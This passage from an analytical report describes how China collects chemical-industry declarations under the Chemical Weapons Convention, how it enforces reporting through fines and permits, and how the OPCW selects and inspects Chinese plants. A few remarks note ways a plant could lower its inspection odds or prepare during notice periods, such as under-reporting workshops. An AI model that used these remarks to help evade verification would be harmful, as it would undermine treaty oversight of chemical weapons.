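China began working on the codes in 2015, when it assigned the China National Chemical Information Center to research them. In 2018 it compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 discrete organic chemicals. Each entry gives the chemical's official name, any common name, registry number, formula, structure, product group code and main use, and shows whether it contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. An employee can use the registry number on a product's label to find its entry, then copy most of what the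 form requires.

In a position paper on industry verification, the People's Republic of China (2023) told other OPCW members that it had cross-checked the catalogue with the Technical Secretariat before publishing it in 2019. Anyone can download the catalogue for free, including companies and officials abroad. China also suggested that the Secretariat build a similar database for all members.

The *Catalogue on Certain Discrete Organic Chemicals* is a guide and does not limit what companies must report. The list is incomplete, as the word "Certain" in its title indicates. A company whose product is not listed has to work out for itself whether it must report the product.

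The specification ranks the codes so that a chemical that fits several gets only one. Companies first look for a code based on the chemical's use, starting with pesticides and then pharmaceutical ingredients. For general-purpose chemicals with no particular use, they follow a different ranking, based on chemical structure or properties. Two companies making the same chemical should therefore choose the same code, which makes it easier for the provincial reviewer to compare them.

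### Changes, corrections and records

Under Article 37 of Order 48, a company that makes Category 2 or 3 chemicals or uses Category 2 chemicals must file a change if it expects to exceed its forecast, at least 20 working days before the additional activity starts. For an unforecast production run starting on 1 September 2026, the company would have to tell the Chinese authorities by about 4 August, and China would have to tell the OPCW by 27 August. The national deadline is earlier than the treaty's because the authorities need time to review the change and send it on.

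Companies may also discover errors after China has submitted its declaration. The specification gives the province 10 working days to have a company correct its data and send the result to the Implementation Office. This deadline applies when local enforcement officers find inaccurate data, when the OPCW writes to ask about an error, or when an inspection report calls for a change. In urgent cases the Implementation Office can set its own time limit. The Office then submits a corrected or supplementary declaration through diplomatic channels. China's domestic deadline leaves plenty of time to answer the OPCW before it sends its 60-day reminder.

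Officials and inspectors can only check old figures if the company still has its records. Order 48 sets these minimum periods:

| Company | Keeps records for at least |
|---|---|
| Producers, users and domestic traders of Category 2 chemicals | 3 years |
| Producers of Category 3 chemicals | 1 year |
| Producers of Category 4 chemicals | 1 year |
| Designated import and export companies | 3 years |

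Order 48 doesn't specify when the one-year retention period begins. If it runs from the date of each record, it is short enough that a Category 4 producer could lawfully discard its records for early January 2025 before filing its data for that year. Companies that want to be ready for an inspection have good reason to keep their records longer.

A producer that closes must hand its records to the city authorities, and a designated trading company must hand them to MIIT. Domestic traders in Category 2 chemicals also send the province their sales records every January and July, which gives officials another set of figures to compare with what producers and users report.

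Article 40 forbids companies from refusing to file, giving false data, or omitting or concealing anything. It also requires the officials who handle the data to protect the companies' commercial and technical secrets. That matters to companies because the filings cover output, capacity and, for Category 2 chemicals, what customers use the product for.

### The size of a declaration

The declaration that China submitted in March 2015 covered 1,425 industrial facilities, according to the country's annual report on carrying out the treaty, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. They were divided as follows:

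| Category | Facilities declared for 2014 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Category 2 | 38 | 3% |
| Category 3 | 176 | 12% |
| Category 4 | 1,211 | 85% |

China declared its Schedule 1 activities separately. These took place at two facilities belonging to a military research body, the Chemical Defense Institute.

Most of the data-collection effort therefore goes into the plants about which the treaty requires the least information. The Chinese government knows more about the 1,211 Category 4 facilities than the OPCW does, because its own forms include each chemical and the amount produced.

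The 2014 total is more than ten years old and may have risen or fallen since. China's chemical industry has grown, but MIIT predicted in its 2016 speech that industrial parks, relocation and stricter safety and environmental standards would reduce the number of companies handling monitored chemicals. Huai wrote in 2016 that China had about a quarter of the world's declared and inspectable industrial facilities. The 2023 position paper repeats that China has more declared facilities than any other member, but gives no number.

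### Hong Kong's separate collection

These mainland deadlines and forms do not apply in Hong Kong, which collects its own data under an ordinance in force since 2004. Its Trade and Industry Department writes to operators it believes may handle scheduled chemicals. The department's circular *Anticipated Activities Involving Scheduled Chemicals in 2027* (2026), dated 15 July, asked operators to reply by 28 July and to complete any report forms by 30 July. Companies that had not received the circular but expected to handle the chemicals could also reply.

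In Hong Kong, customs officers check whether the reports are accurate, rather than industry officials as on the mainland. The declaration thresholds for unscheduled organic chemicals are the same 200 and 30 tonnes. The department's reporting rules require producers above these thresholds to report by 31 January and keep their records for three years, compared with one year on the mainland. The department uses the reports to compile Hong Kong's declarations, which go to the OPCW through the central government.

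## How China enforces the duty to report

A Chinese company that hides its chemical data or refuses to file them faces a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar), which is trivial for a large chemical producer. Production permits give the government more leverage over the companies that need them, but the rules only loosely connect permits to reporting.

### Penalties in national law

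The State Council's Decree 190 contains the larger fines. MIIT's Order 48 has smaller ones for other violations, such as turning away OPCW inspectors.

| Violation | Penalty | Largest fine in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, falsifying or refusing to report data | Fine of up to 50,000 yuan | $7,000 |
| Obstructing checks by Chinese officials | Fine of up to 50,000 yuan | $7,000 |
| Refusing or obstructing an OPCW inspection | Order to correct, warning, and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan | $4,300 |
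| Failing to keep or hand over records | Order to correct, warning, and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan | $4,300 |
| Producing without a permit | Order to correct, then a fine of up to 200,000 yuan if the company misses the deadline; suspension of production in serious cases | $29,000 |
| Using Category 1 or 2 chemicals without approval | Order to correct, then a fine of up to 50,000 yuan if the company misses the deadline | $7,000 |
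| Trading in Category 2 chemicals without a permit | Confiscation of the goods and the illegal income, and a fine of one to two times the illegal turnover | No fixed limit |

Article 24 of the decree, which covers data, lets the province fine a company immediately. Article 21, which covers unlawful production, allows the 200,000-yuan fine only if the company has ignored an order to correct the problem.

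Article 21 is also the only article that allows a province to suspend production. Order 48 applies it to companies that produce without approval or after their permits expire, so a licensed plant that only fails to file its data probably doesn't risk suspension under these rules.

The State Council caps the fines that Chinese ministries can set in their own rules. This probably explains why no fine set by Order 48 itself exceeds 30,000 yuan, even for refusing an international inspection.

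American law has similar fines for bad reporting but much larger ones for refusing inspectors. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 set civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each reporting or record-keeping violation and up to $25,000 for each inspection violation, and the government has since raised both for inflation. Knowing violations are also crimes, punishable by up to a year in prison. Article 25 of Decree 190 leaves serious cases to China's public-order and criminal laws, and the decree sets no prison terms of its own.

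### How Shanghai sets the amount

Local officials decide how much of the maximum a company should pay. Shanghai's economy and information commission has a penalty schedule for monitored chemicals, which took effect in January 2022 and expires on 31 December 2026. For violations of the duty to report, it starts from these amounts:

| What the company did | Starting fine |
|---|---|
| Filed its data late | 10,000 yuan |
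| Deliberately falsified, omitted or concealed data, then corrected them when ordered | 20,000 yuan |
| Deliberately falsified, omitted or concealed data, and missed the deadline to correct them | 30,000 yuan |
| Refused to report, and missed the deadline to comply | 40,000 yuan |

Officials add 5,000 yuan to the fine for one aggravating factor, such as destroying evidence, repeating the offence or causing China to fail an international inspection. Two or more bring the fine to the maximum of 50,000 yuan. Officials subtract 5,000 yuan for each mitigating factor, such as telling them about violations they had not discovered, down to a minimum fine of 5,000 yuan.

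If a Shanghai company deliberately leaves a workshop out of its filing and ignores an order to add it, the fine starts at 30,000 yuan. The fine rises to 35,000 yuan if the company also destroys the workshop's records, and to 50,000 if the omission then causes the site to fail an OPCW inspection.

The schedule lists no penalty for an honest mistake in data filed on time. Companies therefore have little reason to hide errors they find later, which helps the government because it must send corrections to the OPCW.

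The fines for refusing an OPCW inspection are low by comparison. A company that turns inspectors away but admits them when ordered gets only a warning. If it keeps refusing, the fine starts at 10,000 yuan, the same as for filing data late, and rises to 30,000 yuan if the consequences are serious. A refusal could embarrass China internationally in a way that a late form would not, so officials would probably not rely on this fine alone.

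Shanghai uses the treaty's declaration thresholds to set fines for unlicensed production. A company that misses the deadline to correct the problem is fined 80,000 yuan if its output was below the threshold and 130,000 yuan if it was above. The fine for unlicensed production of a Category 1 chemical is the full 200,000 yuan.

### Why permits may matter more than fines

For a company that sells 100 million yuan of a Category 3 chemical each year, the largest fine for refusing to report is 0.05 per cent of those sales. If MIIT refused to renew the company's production permit, the company would lose all of those sales. It has to apply for renewal every five years, so its managers have a reason to keep good records and stay on good terms with the industry department, even if no one ever fines the company.

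An honest company also gains little by hiding its data. It saves some staff time and perhaps avoids an inspection, but its production is legal and the officials who handle its figures must keep its commercial secrets. A small fine may be enough to make companies report when the burden is so light. It would do much less to deter a company that was making something illegal or thought disclosure would expose a valuable secret.

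However, the permit is a limited tool against bad reporting. The five-year clean-record condition does not cover false or missing data, so MIIT would have to base any refusal to renew on the vaguer ground that the company could not carry out the treaty. Refusal could also come years after the violation. A company that received its permit in January 2026 and concealed data in 2027 would not have to apply for renewal until mid-2030.

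Many declared plants make only Category 4 chemicals that contain no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, so they have no permit for the government to revoke. For these plants, the government has to rely on fines, local supervision and its powers under other laws.

Publicity adds some pressure on every company, with or without a permit. Article 55 of Order 48 requires officials to publish penalties for breaking the monitored-chemicals rules. A published penalty could worry a company's customers, lenders or investors more than the fine itself, particularly if the violation involved a chemical weapons treaty.

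These are reasons to expect companies to comply, but they don't show that companies report because of the permits or the penalties. Showing that would require something like comparing filing errors before and after a rule change, or between producers that need permits and those that don't.

### Random checks in Chongqing

Chongqing's 2025 plan for random checks is an example of routine enforcement. The city planned to check two companies, which were 18 per cent of its monitored-chemical companies, so it had only about 11 in total. Its economy and information commission planned to choose both the companies and the officials who would visit them by lot, with the commission's internal discipline office watching the draw. Choosing the officials at random makes it harder for a company to cultivate a friendly inspector.

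At least two officials had to make each visit, and they could bring outside experts. They would listen to the company's account of its work, look around the site, and check its documents and ledgers. They would then give their findings, hear the company's response and return to check any corrections. The plan listed five main subjects:

- approvals to build, produce, trade or use
- management systems for production, storage, transport and purchasing
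- the data and purposes that the company had reported
- its records
- its preparations for an OPCW inspection

The commission would choose some of these subjects for a mandatory checklist, so a visit might not cover all five. It announced the plan more than two months before the first visits could begin, which gave every company time to prepare its records. Some advance notice may be useful in a system that depends on good records.

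The rate of checks was similar two years earlier, when the commission's previous plan, *2023年度监控化学品“双随机、一公开”执法检查工作方案* (2023), called for randomly selecting 20 per cent of companies. The city sets a much higher rate for explosives makers. 重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *2026年度民用爆炸物品生产销售企业“双随机、一公开”执法检查工作方案* (2026) set it at 57 per cent of producers, or four companies, for 2026.

If Chongqing randomly checked 18 per cent of its chemical companies every year, a company would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding a check throughout a five-year permit period. Even if every check exposed hidden data and led to the maximum fine, a company that concealed data would pay an average of only 9,000 yuan a year, or about $1,300. The random checks and fines are therefore a weak deterrent by themselves.

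Officials have other ways to find violations. Under the Chongqing plan, they check a company immediately, without a draw, if they receive a specific complaint from the public. City and provincial officials also review every company's filing each year. The draw covers only known companies, so it can't find a producer that never registered.

### Penalty cases

General searches of the Chinese-language web found no published decision penalising a company under the monitored-chemicals rules, for bad reporting or anything else. Official penalty databases and chemical companies' prospectuses may contain some. Without a known case, actual fines cannot be compared with Shanghai's schedule.

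Officials have published many penalties under chemical safety laws. On 17 November 2026, a county emergency-management bureau in Shandong fined Shandong Sanmu Chemical 200,000 yuan for trading in hazardous chemicals without a permit and confiscated about 1.25 million yuan of illegal income, according to 半岛网's *罚款 20 万元！山东三木化工有限公司未取得危险化学品经营许可证从事危化品经营被处罚* (2026). The province's enforcement website published the decision. The new Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law sets a minimum fine of 100,000 yuan for this offence, twice the maximum for hiding data under Decree 190.

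The Ministry of Emergency Management also publicises cases of illegal production. *应急管理部公布3起化工非法生产典型案例* (唐 2026), a state television report from July, describes three. Two involved chemicals containing fluorine, so their producers should also have needed permits under Decree 190.

In the first of these, officials in Xinji, Hebei province, found an unapproved plant making difluoromethane in a rented building, along with 17 tonnes of the product and 20 tonnes of hydrofluoric acid. They dismantled the equipment, fined the landlord 200,000 yuan and confiscated 100,000 yuan of its income. Police opened a criminal investigation into the producer. In the second, a company in Shangqiu, Henan province, was making a fluorine-containing intermediate called 3-nitro-4-chlorobenzotrifluoride without a business licence or a safety permit. Officials sealed the site and dismantled the equipment, and police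 opened an investigation.

The published accounts of both cases mention emergency-management officials and police, but not the industry department or the monitored-chemicals rules. When an unlicensed plant breaks several laws, officials may use the safety laws because they have heavier penalties. There would then be few cases under the monitored-chemicals rules, even if officials regularly closed illegal plants.

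In September, 唐 reported three more cases under the same title. In one, a company in Hebei had sublet a workshop to tenants who illegally made 1-naphthylamine, a hazardous chemical. Officials fined the company 2.903 million yuan, about 58 times the maximum fine for hiding monitored-chemical data. A court sentenced the organiser to eight months in prison and a technician to six. These cases are good evidence that Chinese authorities can find and punish illegal chemical producers, but they concern safety rather than false declarations.

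Penalties for bad reporting may be hard to find because most companies file correctly, since filing is cheap and officials train them to do it. Officials may also correct errors without imposing a penalty. Under Chongqing's 2021 penalty rules, which follow national law, industry officials are not to penalise a minor violation if the company corrects it promptly and it causes no harm. A company can also avoid a penalty for a first offence with minor consequences, or if it proves it was not at fault. A company that left out a product by mistake and corrected its form the next week would probably avoid a penalty.

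Xinjiang's industry department took a similar approach when it forwarded Order 48. It told local offices to guide and urge companies to improve their basic management, put someone in charge of data and prepare plans for international inspections. Teaching the region's many small companies to file may have achieved more than fining them.

Weak enforcement could also explain the lack of cases. MIIT acknowledged in 2016 that some local authorities supervised poorly, and officials who don't check companies' figures are unlikely to find violations to penalise. Officials may also have imposed penalties that received little attention, or withheld details to protect secrets, as the Chongqing plan allows them to do with the results of its checks.

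OPCW inspections, such as the three that MIIT reported in November 2026, provide more direct evidence that companies report accurately than a lack of fines does. But they cover only the plants that inspectors visited.

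## How the OPCW selects and inspects Chinese plants

The OPCW chooses which declared plants its inspectors visit, so China cannot offer only its best ones. *Data Analytics and the CWC*, by the OPCW officials Gulay and Forman (2015), reports that 4,278 OCPF sites worldwide were open to inspection in 2015 and that the budget covered 169 visits, enough for about 4 per cent of them. How the OPCW picks sites therefore affects how much a country's inspection results can reveal about its uninspected plants.

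### How the OPCW chooses sites

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The table compares this total with the number the OPCW budgeted for ten years earlier.

| Class | Budgeted for 2015 | Carried out in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | 10 |
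| OCPF | 169 | 130 |
| Total | 241 | 200 |

The Technical Secretariat assesses the risk that each Schedule 2 site poses to decide how often inspectors should return. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for companies, reports that inspectors have visited British Schedule 2 sites every three to four years on average.

The Secretariat chooses Schedule 3 and OCPF sites at random. For OCPFs, the treaty requires it to weight the draw by two main factors, a fair geographical spread and what it knows about each site and its activities. States can also propose sites on a basis that members agree on, but the method Gulay and Forman described used only the first two factors.

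When OCPF inspections began in 2000, the OPCW first drew a state, with equal odds for each, and then a site within that state. A site in a country with five plants was therefore far more likely to be inspected than one in a country with a thousand. Since 2008, the OPCW has drawn sites in a single step that takes account of how many each state has.

Under the method in use since 2012, the Secretariat scores each OCPF site with this formula:

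A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of plants on the site that make discrete organic chemicals. M reflects the site's output range, and G reflects its main activities, as shown by its product group codes. P depends on whether the site has a PSF plant, and A depends on whether inspectors have been there before. Because of the exponent, a site with four plants scores eight times as high as an otherwise identical site with one.

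The Secretariat divides sites it has never inspected into pools A, B and C, presumably by score, and puts those it has inspected into pool D. In 2015 it reserved 20 per cent of OCPF inspections for pool D. It drew 85 per cent of the rest from pool A, 10 per cent from pool B and 5 per cent from pool C. That meant 34 repeat inspections and 135 first visits, about 115 of them to pool A sites. These percentages may have changed since.

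Before the draw, staff check the declarations and run several simulations. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the selection program. A government influences the draw mainly through the data it has declared, which makes errors in those data more serious. If a company with four workshops reports only two, its site's score falls by almost two thirds.

### The ceiling on inspections in one state

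Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limits how many Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a state can receive in a calendar year. The combined limit is three plus 5 per cent of the sites the state has declared in the two classes, or 20, whichever is lower. No OCPF site can receive more than two of these inspections in a year.

The 20-inspection limit applies to any state with more than 340 declared sites, and the larger the state's industry, the smaller the share of sites that inspectors can reach:

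| Declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites | Three plus 5 per cent | Most inspections in a year | Largest share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,387 (China for 2014) | 72 | 20 | 1.4% |

At 20 inspections a year, inspectors would need about 69 years to visit each of 1,387 sites once. The interval is somewhat shorter for sites open to routine inspection, because some declared sites are below the inspection threshold.

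The ceiling probably keeps China's share of inspections well below its share of the world's plants. According to Huai Jinpeng, then a vice-minister, China had about a quarter of all declared and inspectable industrial facilities in 2016. A quarter of the 140 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections in 2025 would have been 35.

Schedule 2 inspections do not count towards the limit of 20. MIIT reported 28 inspections of Chinese civilian industry in 2026 by 28 November. If the OPCW kept to that limit, at least eight of them were probably at Schedule 2 sites.

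### From notice to arrival

Once the OPCW has chosen a plant, the inspection follows a procedure based on the treaty, so the steps in the British guide should be broadly the same in China. The main differences are between classes of chemicals:

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before arrival at the plant | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Normal time limit | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
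| Past records checked | Three calendar years | One calendar year | One calendar year |
| Check on quantities | Full balance of the chemical | Full balance of the chemical | Total output |

The OPCW must notify the Chinese government at least 120 hours before inspectors arrive at a Category 4 plant. That gives the plant time to collect its records and prepare staff, and possibly to move something it does not want inspectors to see, although removing the traces of a production line is harder than moving a drum of chemicals.

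In the United States, officials ask the company whether it consents to the inspection and seek a warrant if it refuses, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. MIIT's Order 48 legally requires any plant above the treaty's inspection threshold to accept the inspection, without asking for its consent.

A team usually has two to four inspectors, all full-time OPCW staff whom the host government has accepted in advance. They enter through an airport the government has designated. In Britain, officials check the inspectors' United Nations passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. They also open the inspection mandate, which is signed by the Director-General, names the plant and the team, and sets out the aims of the visit. The host government must get the team to the plant within 12 hours of its arrival in the country.

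### At the plant

The visit begins with a briefing by the company, which can last up to three hours and does not count towards the time limit. At an OCPF, inspectors may first learn here what the plant makes, because the declaration does not have to name its chemicals. The company explains its history, the site's layout, its products and how it arrived at its declared figures.

The inspectors may then take a quick tour before they agree a plan with the company and the government's escorts. Inspectors concentrate on the plants that make the declared chemicals, but typically also ask to see control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and disused plants. They often ask to see the first-aid room, probably because a site that secretly made nerve agents would need antidotes. They can watch staff operate the equipment but do not operate it themselves.

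Next they compare the declaration with the company's production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. For scheduled chemicals they draw up a mass balance to check whether the quantities add up. Suppose a Schedule 2 plant started the year with 5 tonnes of a chemical and made 40 more. It turned 22 tonnes into other products, sold 15 and lost 1 as waste, so it should have 7 tonnes left. If its records and warehouse show only 4, the company has to explain where the other 3 went.

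At an OCPF, inspectors verify only the total output of the declared chemicals. They also have weaker rights to documents there. Under Part IX, they may have access to records where they and the host government agree that it would help the inspection.

China's record-keeping rules could leave inspectors without some of the records they need at this stage. An inspection in November 2026 would cover all of 2025, including records up to 22 months old, but producers of Category 3 and 4 chemicals may be allowed to discard theirs after a year.

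Inspectors can also take samples, but they do so only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. Plant staff draw the sample while the inspectors watch. The team usually analyses it on site, which requires about 20 square metres of laboratory space and often two extra inspectors. At an OCPF, inspectors use sampling to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. If the results leave a question open, the team can send samples to an outside laboratory designated by the OPCW, but only if the host government agrees.

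The team and the host government can agree to extend the time limit. Inspectors could insist on working around the clock, but they normally try to keep to the plant's working hours.

### The two reports

Inspectors have 24 hours after finishing an inspection to write a preliminary report. The company and the escorts review a draft, correct errors and point out sensitive business information. Both sides then sign the report. British officials also make sure that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking documents without the company's permission.

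The team leader discusses the findings with supervisors in The Hague, and the OPCW usually issues the final report within about two weeks. The host government can comment on it before the file closes.

Each discrepancy falls into one of three groups. The mildest covers small mistakes, such as a wrong address or number of workshops, which the state can correct in its next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, such as a company's failure to declare a plant, and the state normally has to submit a corrected declaration. An "uncertainty", which is very rare, means that inspectors could not confirm something essential because the plant lacked records or denied them access.

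According to the BIS handbook, the OPCW does not give plants a pass or fail grade, so when MIIT announces that a Chinese plant has "passed", it is summarizing the result in its own words. It may do this before the final report exists. MIIT published its notice on the inspections of 22 to 28 November 2026 on 1 December, three days after they ended, so it probably relied on the preliminary findings. A plant with minor discrepancies in its declaration could also "pass" in this sense.

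### What inspectors can see

At every Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or OCPF site, inspectors must establish that the company's activities match its declaration and that it has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and, especially, is not making any. At Schedule 2 sites, they must also check that nobody is diverting the declared chemicals to weapons. They do not have to judge whether the company is efficient, safe or profitable, and they have no general right to learn how it makes its products.

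The treaty protects trade secrets through managed access, which lets a host government control how inspectors see sensitive places and documents. Staff can cover equipment, log off computers, remove unrelated papers or black out parts of a document. They can plan a route that avoids a sensitive area or admit only one or two inspectors. Under another method, random selective access, inspectors choose a few buildings or files from a larger group and see only those.

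For example, a pesticide maker might want to hide the temperature settings that give it a higher yield than its competitors. It could cover that part of the control-room display and still show inspectors the reactor, the deliveries of raw materials and the daily output. The inspectors could then confirm what the plant makes without learning the settings.

A host government that restricts access must still show that the plant complies. The British guide warns companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. Inspectors can record an uncertainty if the restrictions prevent them from confirming that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

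Inspectors have more limited access to the rest of an OCPF site. To see other parts to clear up an ambiguity, they must agree on the extent of access with the host government, so an unrelated workshop could remain partly or entirely closed to them.

The treaty gives the state the right to manage access at OCPFs, so a Chinese company that wants to protect a secret has to work through its government's escorts. Order 48 requires companies to let inspectors see the facilities and areas covered by the inspection mandate, but it sets out no procedure for managed access. Chinese companies must already give the government much more detail than it passes on to the OPCW, so managed access protects their secrets mainly from foreigners.

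The treaty allows a more intrusive procedure, the challenge inspection, for suspected violations. Any member state can request one at any site in another member state, declared or not, with only 12 hours' notice. The inspection can last up to 84 hours and involve a larger team. No state has ever requested one, so Chinese companies have experienced only routine inspections.

### How China receives inspectors

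Articles 42 and 43 of Order 48 divide the work between the plant and the local government. The plant must:

- supply the data that the inspection needs and answer inspectors' questions promptly
- let inspectors into the areas covered by their mandate
- cooperate with sampling and analysis
- provide workspace, communications and suitable working conditions for the inspectors and their escorts

The local industry department, or another office the local government has chosen, must coordinate transport, security and health services. A factory could not easily arrange these alone at five days' notice, particularly if it is far from the airport where the team arrives.

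Order 48 requires plants to accommodate the escorts but does not define their job. In Britain, two government officials and a technical adviser from a defence laboratory accompany each inspection team. They check the inspectors' equipment, speak for the company when a question arises and make sure the inspectors stay within the treaty's limits. Chinese escorts probably do much the same, and they also have to deal with a language barrier.

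China practises for these visits. On 29 August 2016 the Implementation Office held a mock inspection at Urumqi Petrochemical, a plant in Xinjiang belonging to the state oil company CNPC. According to the office's account (NCIO 2025), the people playing the inspectors spoke English and talked to the Chinese escorts through an interpreter. A plant representative gave the briefing and answered questions. The team then visited production facilities, the control room, the analysis room and a repair workshop, and checked annual and monthly reports, logs, ledgers and the business licence.

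The team concluded that the site's activities matched its declaration and that the site had no Schedule 1 chemicals. About 50 people from local government offices and major companies watched the drill. Xinjiang's own office for the treaty had activated its plan for receiving a routine OPCW inspection beforehand, so officials also tested the regional arrangements.

A drill run by the government is weak evidence that the plant's figures were right. It more strongly suggests that the government thinks plants and local officials need to learn how to handle inspections. NCIO also reported that the drill had found problems, but did not describe them.

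OPCW teams often visit several Chinese plants on one trip, which the organisation calls sequential inspections. Between 22 and 28 November 2026, inspectors visited three Category 4 producers: Zhejiang Guobang Pharmaceutical and Shangyu Yingtai Fine Chemical in Shaoxing, and Anhui Jinxuan Technology in Chuzhou, in neighbouring Anhui province. Two weeks earlier, they had visited the three plants in Shanghai and Jiangsu that MIIT reported in mid-November.

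MIIT did not say whether the same team visited all three plants in each group, but it would have been possible. Three 24-hour inspections, each followed by up to 24 hours of report writing, take at most six days, and each group of visits lasted seven. Using the same team would allow one flight from The Hague to cover three inspections.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, China accepted inspections in two consecutive weeks, arranged long trips between Schedule 2 plants in different provinces, opened five temporary points of entry and let inspection teams enter during public holidays. These measures helped the OPCW reduce its backlog.

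### China's 2023 proposals

In its May 2023 position paper on industry verification, China proposed changes to how the OPCW selects plants. Its general principle was that reforms should make inspections more effective without further burdening industry. It wanted simpler procedures for sequential inspections and less discretion for inspectors in evaluating results. It also argued that the Secretariat should get member states' approval before adopting even temporary measures.

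China's first specific proposal concerned Schedule 2B04, a group of phosphorus chemicals that includes many flame retardants. Demand for them has grown because of environmental and health concerns about older flame retardants that contain halogens. According to China's paper, 2B04 sites now make up 60 to 70 per cent of all declared Schedule 2 facilities and are affecting the OPCW's inspection plans. China asked the Secretariat to review the risk of these sites and to inspect them less often after the first visit.

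Efficiency is a reasonable argument for this. A Schedule 2 inspection can last four times as long as an OCPF inspection. If every inspection had run to its maximum length, the 49 Schedule 2 inspections in 2025 would have taken 4,704 hours, compared with 3,360 hours for all 140 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections. Inspectors who have already visited a flame-retardant plant several times and found nothing wrong may learn more at a chemical plant they have never seen.

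The second proposal concerned OCPFs. China cited a Secretariat assessment that the number of states with uninspected OCPF sites would fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years. Because the OPCW reserves most OCPF inspections for sites it has never visited, states with few plants drop out of the main draw once inspectors have visited all their plants. First inspections then concentrate in countries with many plants, including China.

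China suggested treating a site as uninspected again after a certain period, which would return these smaller states to the main draw. Other repeat inspections could focus on sites where inspectors had found serious problems, or where output or the number of facilities had changed significantly. China also wanted the draw to depend primarily on geographical spread.

The treaty only partly supports these ideas. Part IX lists geographical spread first among its weighting factors, but does not give it priority over the others. China also cited a 2011 OPCW guideline that inspections in any one state should be no more than about eight years apart. That guideline applies to states, so it does not mean that an individual site needs another visit after eight years.

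One objection to the proposals is that they would reduce scrutiny of China, which has more declared plants than any other member. The effect would probably be greatest for Schedule 2, where the ceiling of 20 does not apply. China declared 38 Category 2 facilities for 2014. If inspectors visited each as often as they visit British sites, China would receive about 10 to 13 Schedule 2 inspections a year. If two thirds of those were at 2B04 sites, inspecting these sites half as often would mean three or four fewer inspections a year.

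The chemicals' similarity to sarin and VX somewhat strengthens the objection, because a company that handles them in bulk has materials and experience that would be useful for making nerve agents. This is a good reason to judge each site by its equipment and past inspection results instead of inspecting the whole group less often, though it doesn't mean every flame-retardant plant needs a visit every three years.

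The OCPF proposals would have less predictable effects. A stronger preference for geographical spread would move inspections towards states with few plants, but the ceiling already limits China's number, so China would lose inspections only if the change pushed it below that ceiling. Returning old sites to the main draw could make inspectors more likely to revisit Chinese plants they first saw many years ago. Focusing on sites with past problems or rapid growth would also make sense, whichever country proposed it.

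### Selection in 2025 and 2026

The OPCW does not appear to have adopted China's proposals or otherwise changed its selection rules in 2025 or 2026. The Executive Council discussed verification in March 2026, and the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records no change to site selection under that agenda item. The OPCW does not appear to have cut Schedule 2 inspections either, since it carried out seven more in 2025 than it had budgeted for in 2015.

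The number of inspections is changing, however. In the OPCW (2025) budget decision, member states approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 a year, and India called the 2027 figure a restoration of that level, not an increase, in its budget statement, *Agenda Item 13* (2025).

Both targets are uncertain. The Director-General warned in March 2026 that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's plan. By then it had carried out 45 inspections, roughly on schedule. Members approved only a preliminary budget for 2027, and the Executive Council took a further decision on it in October 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents*.

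Even if the OPCW carries out all 241 inspections in 2027, the ceiling will limit China to 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections. Any increase beyond that would have to come from Schedule 2, where China has asked for fewer repeat visits.

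## China's inspection record from 1997 to 2026

According to MIIT, China had received 570 industry inspections by 28 November 2026, including 28 that year. The government presents the total as proof that it takes the treaty seriously. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from the State Council Information Office, calls China the first member to receive more than 500 inspections of civilian plants and repeats China's claim to be the most inspected member.

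### The count since 1997

China has published running totals of inspections at irregular intervals. Some totals include OPCW visits concerning chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China, and some include inspections of the military's Schedule 1 facilities. The table lists these separately, and an asterisk marks a figure calculated by subtraction.

| Date | All inspections | Abandoned Japanese weapons | Article VI, including Schedule 1 | Civilian industry only |
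|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 429 | 100 | 329* | |
| End of 2016 | 467 | 107 | 360* | |
| End of 2017 | | | 391* | |
| End of 2022 | | | 466* | |
| April 2023 | 621 | 146 | 475 | |
| End of 2024 | 701 | | | 508 |
| End of 2025 | | | | 542* |
| 28 November 2026 | | | | 570 |

The first two rows come from China's annual report on the treaty, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, and from the chapter *On-site Inspections by OPCW* in the next year's edition. The April 2023 figures come from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023).

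The figure of 34 inspections for 2025 is fairly reliable. MIIT numbered the last inspection of November 2026 as the 28th of the year and the 570th overall, so China had received 542 by the end of 2025. The white paper gives 508 by the end of 2024, a difference of 34. Both sources count only inspections of civilian industry.

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are harder to reconcile. The Foreign Ministry counted 84 Article VI inspections between 2018 and April 2023, and China's position paper to the OPCW counted 75 by the end of 2022. These counts imply nine inspections in the first months of 2023 and a cumulative total of 466 at the end of 2022. Reaching 508 two years later takes only 42 more, which is surprisingly few given that the ministry reported that inspections had returned to their pre-pandemic level.

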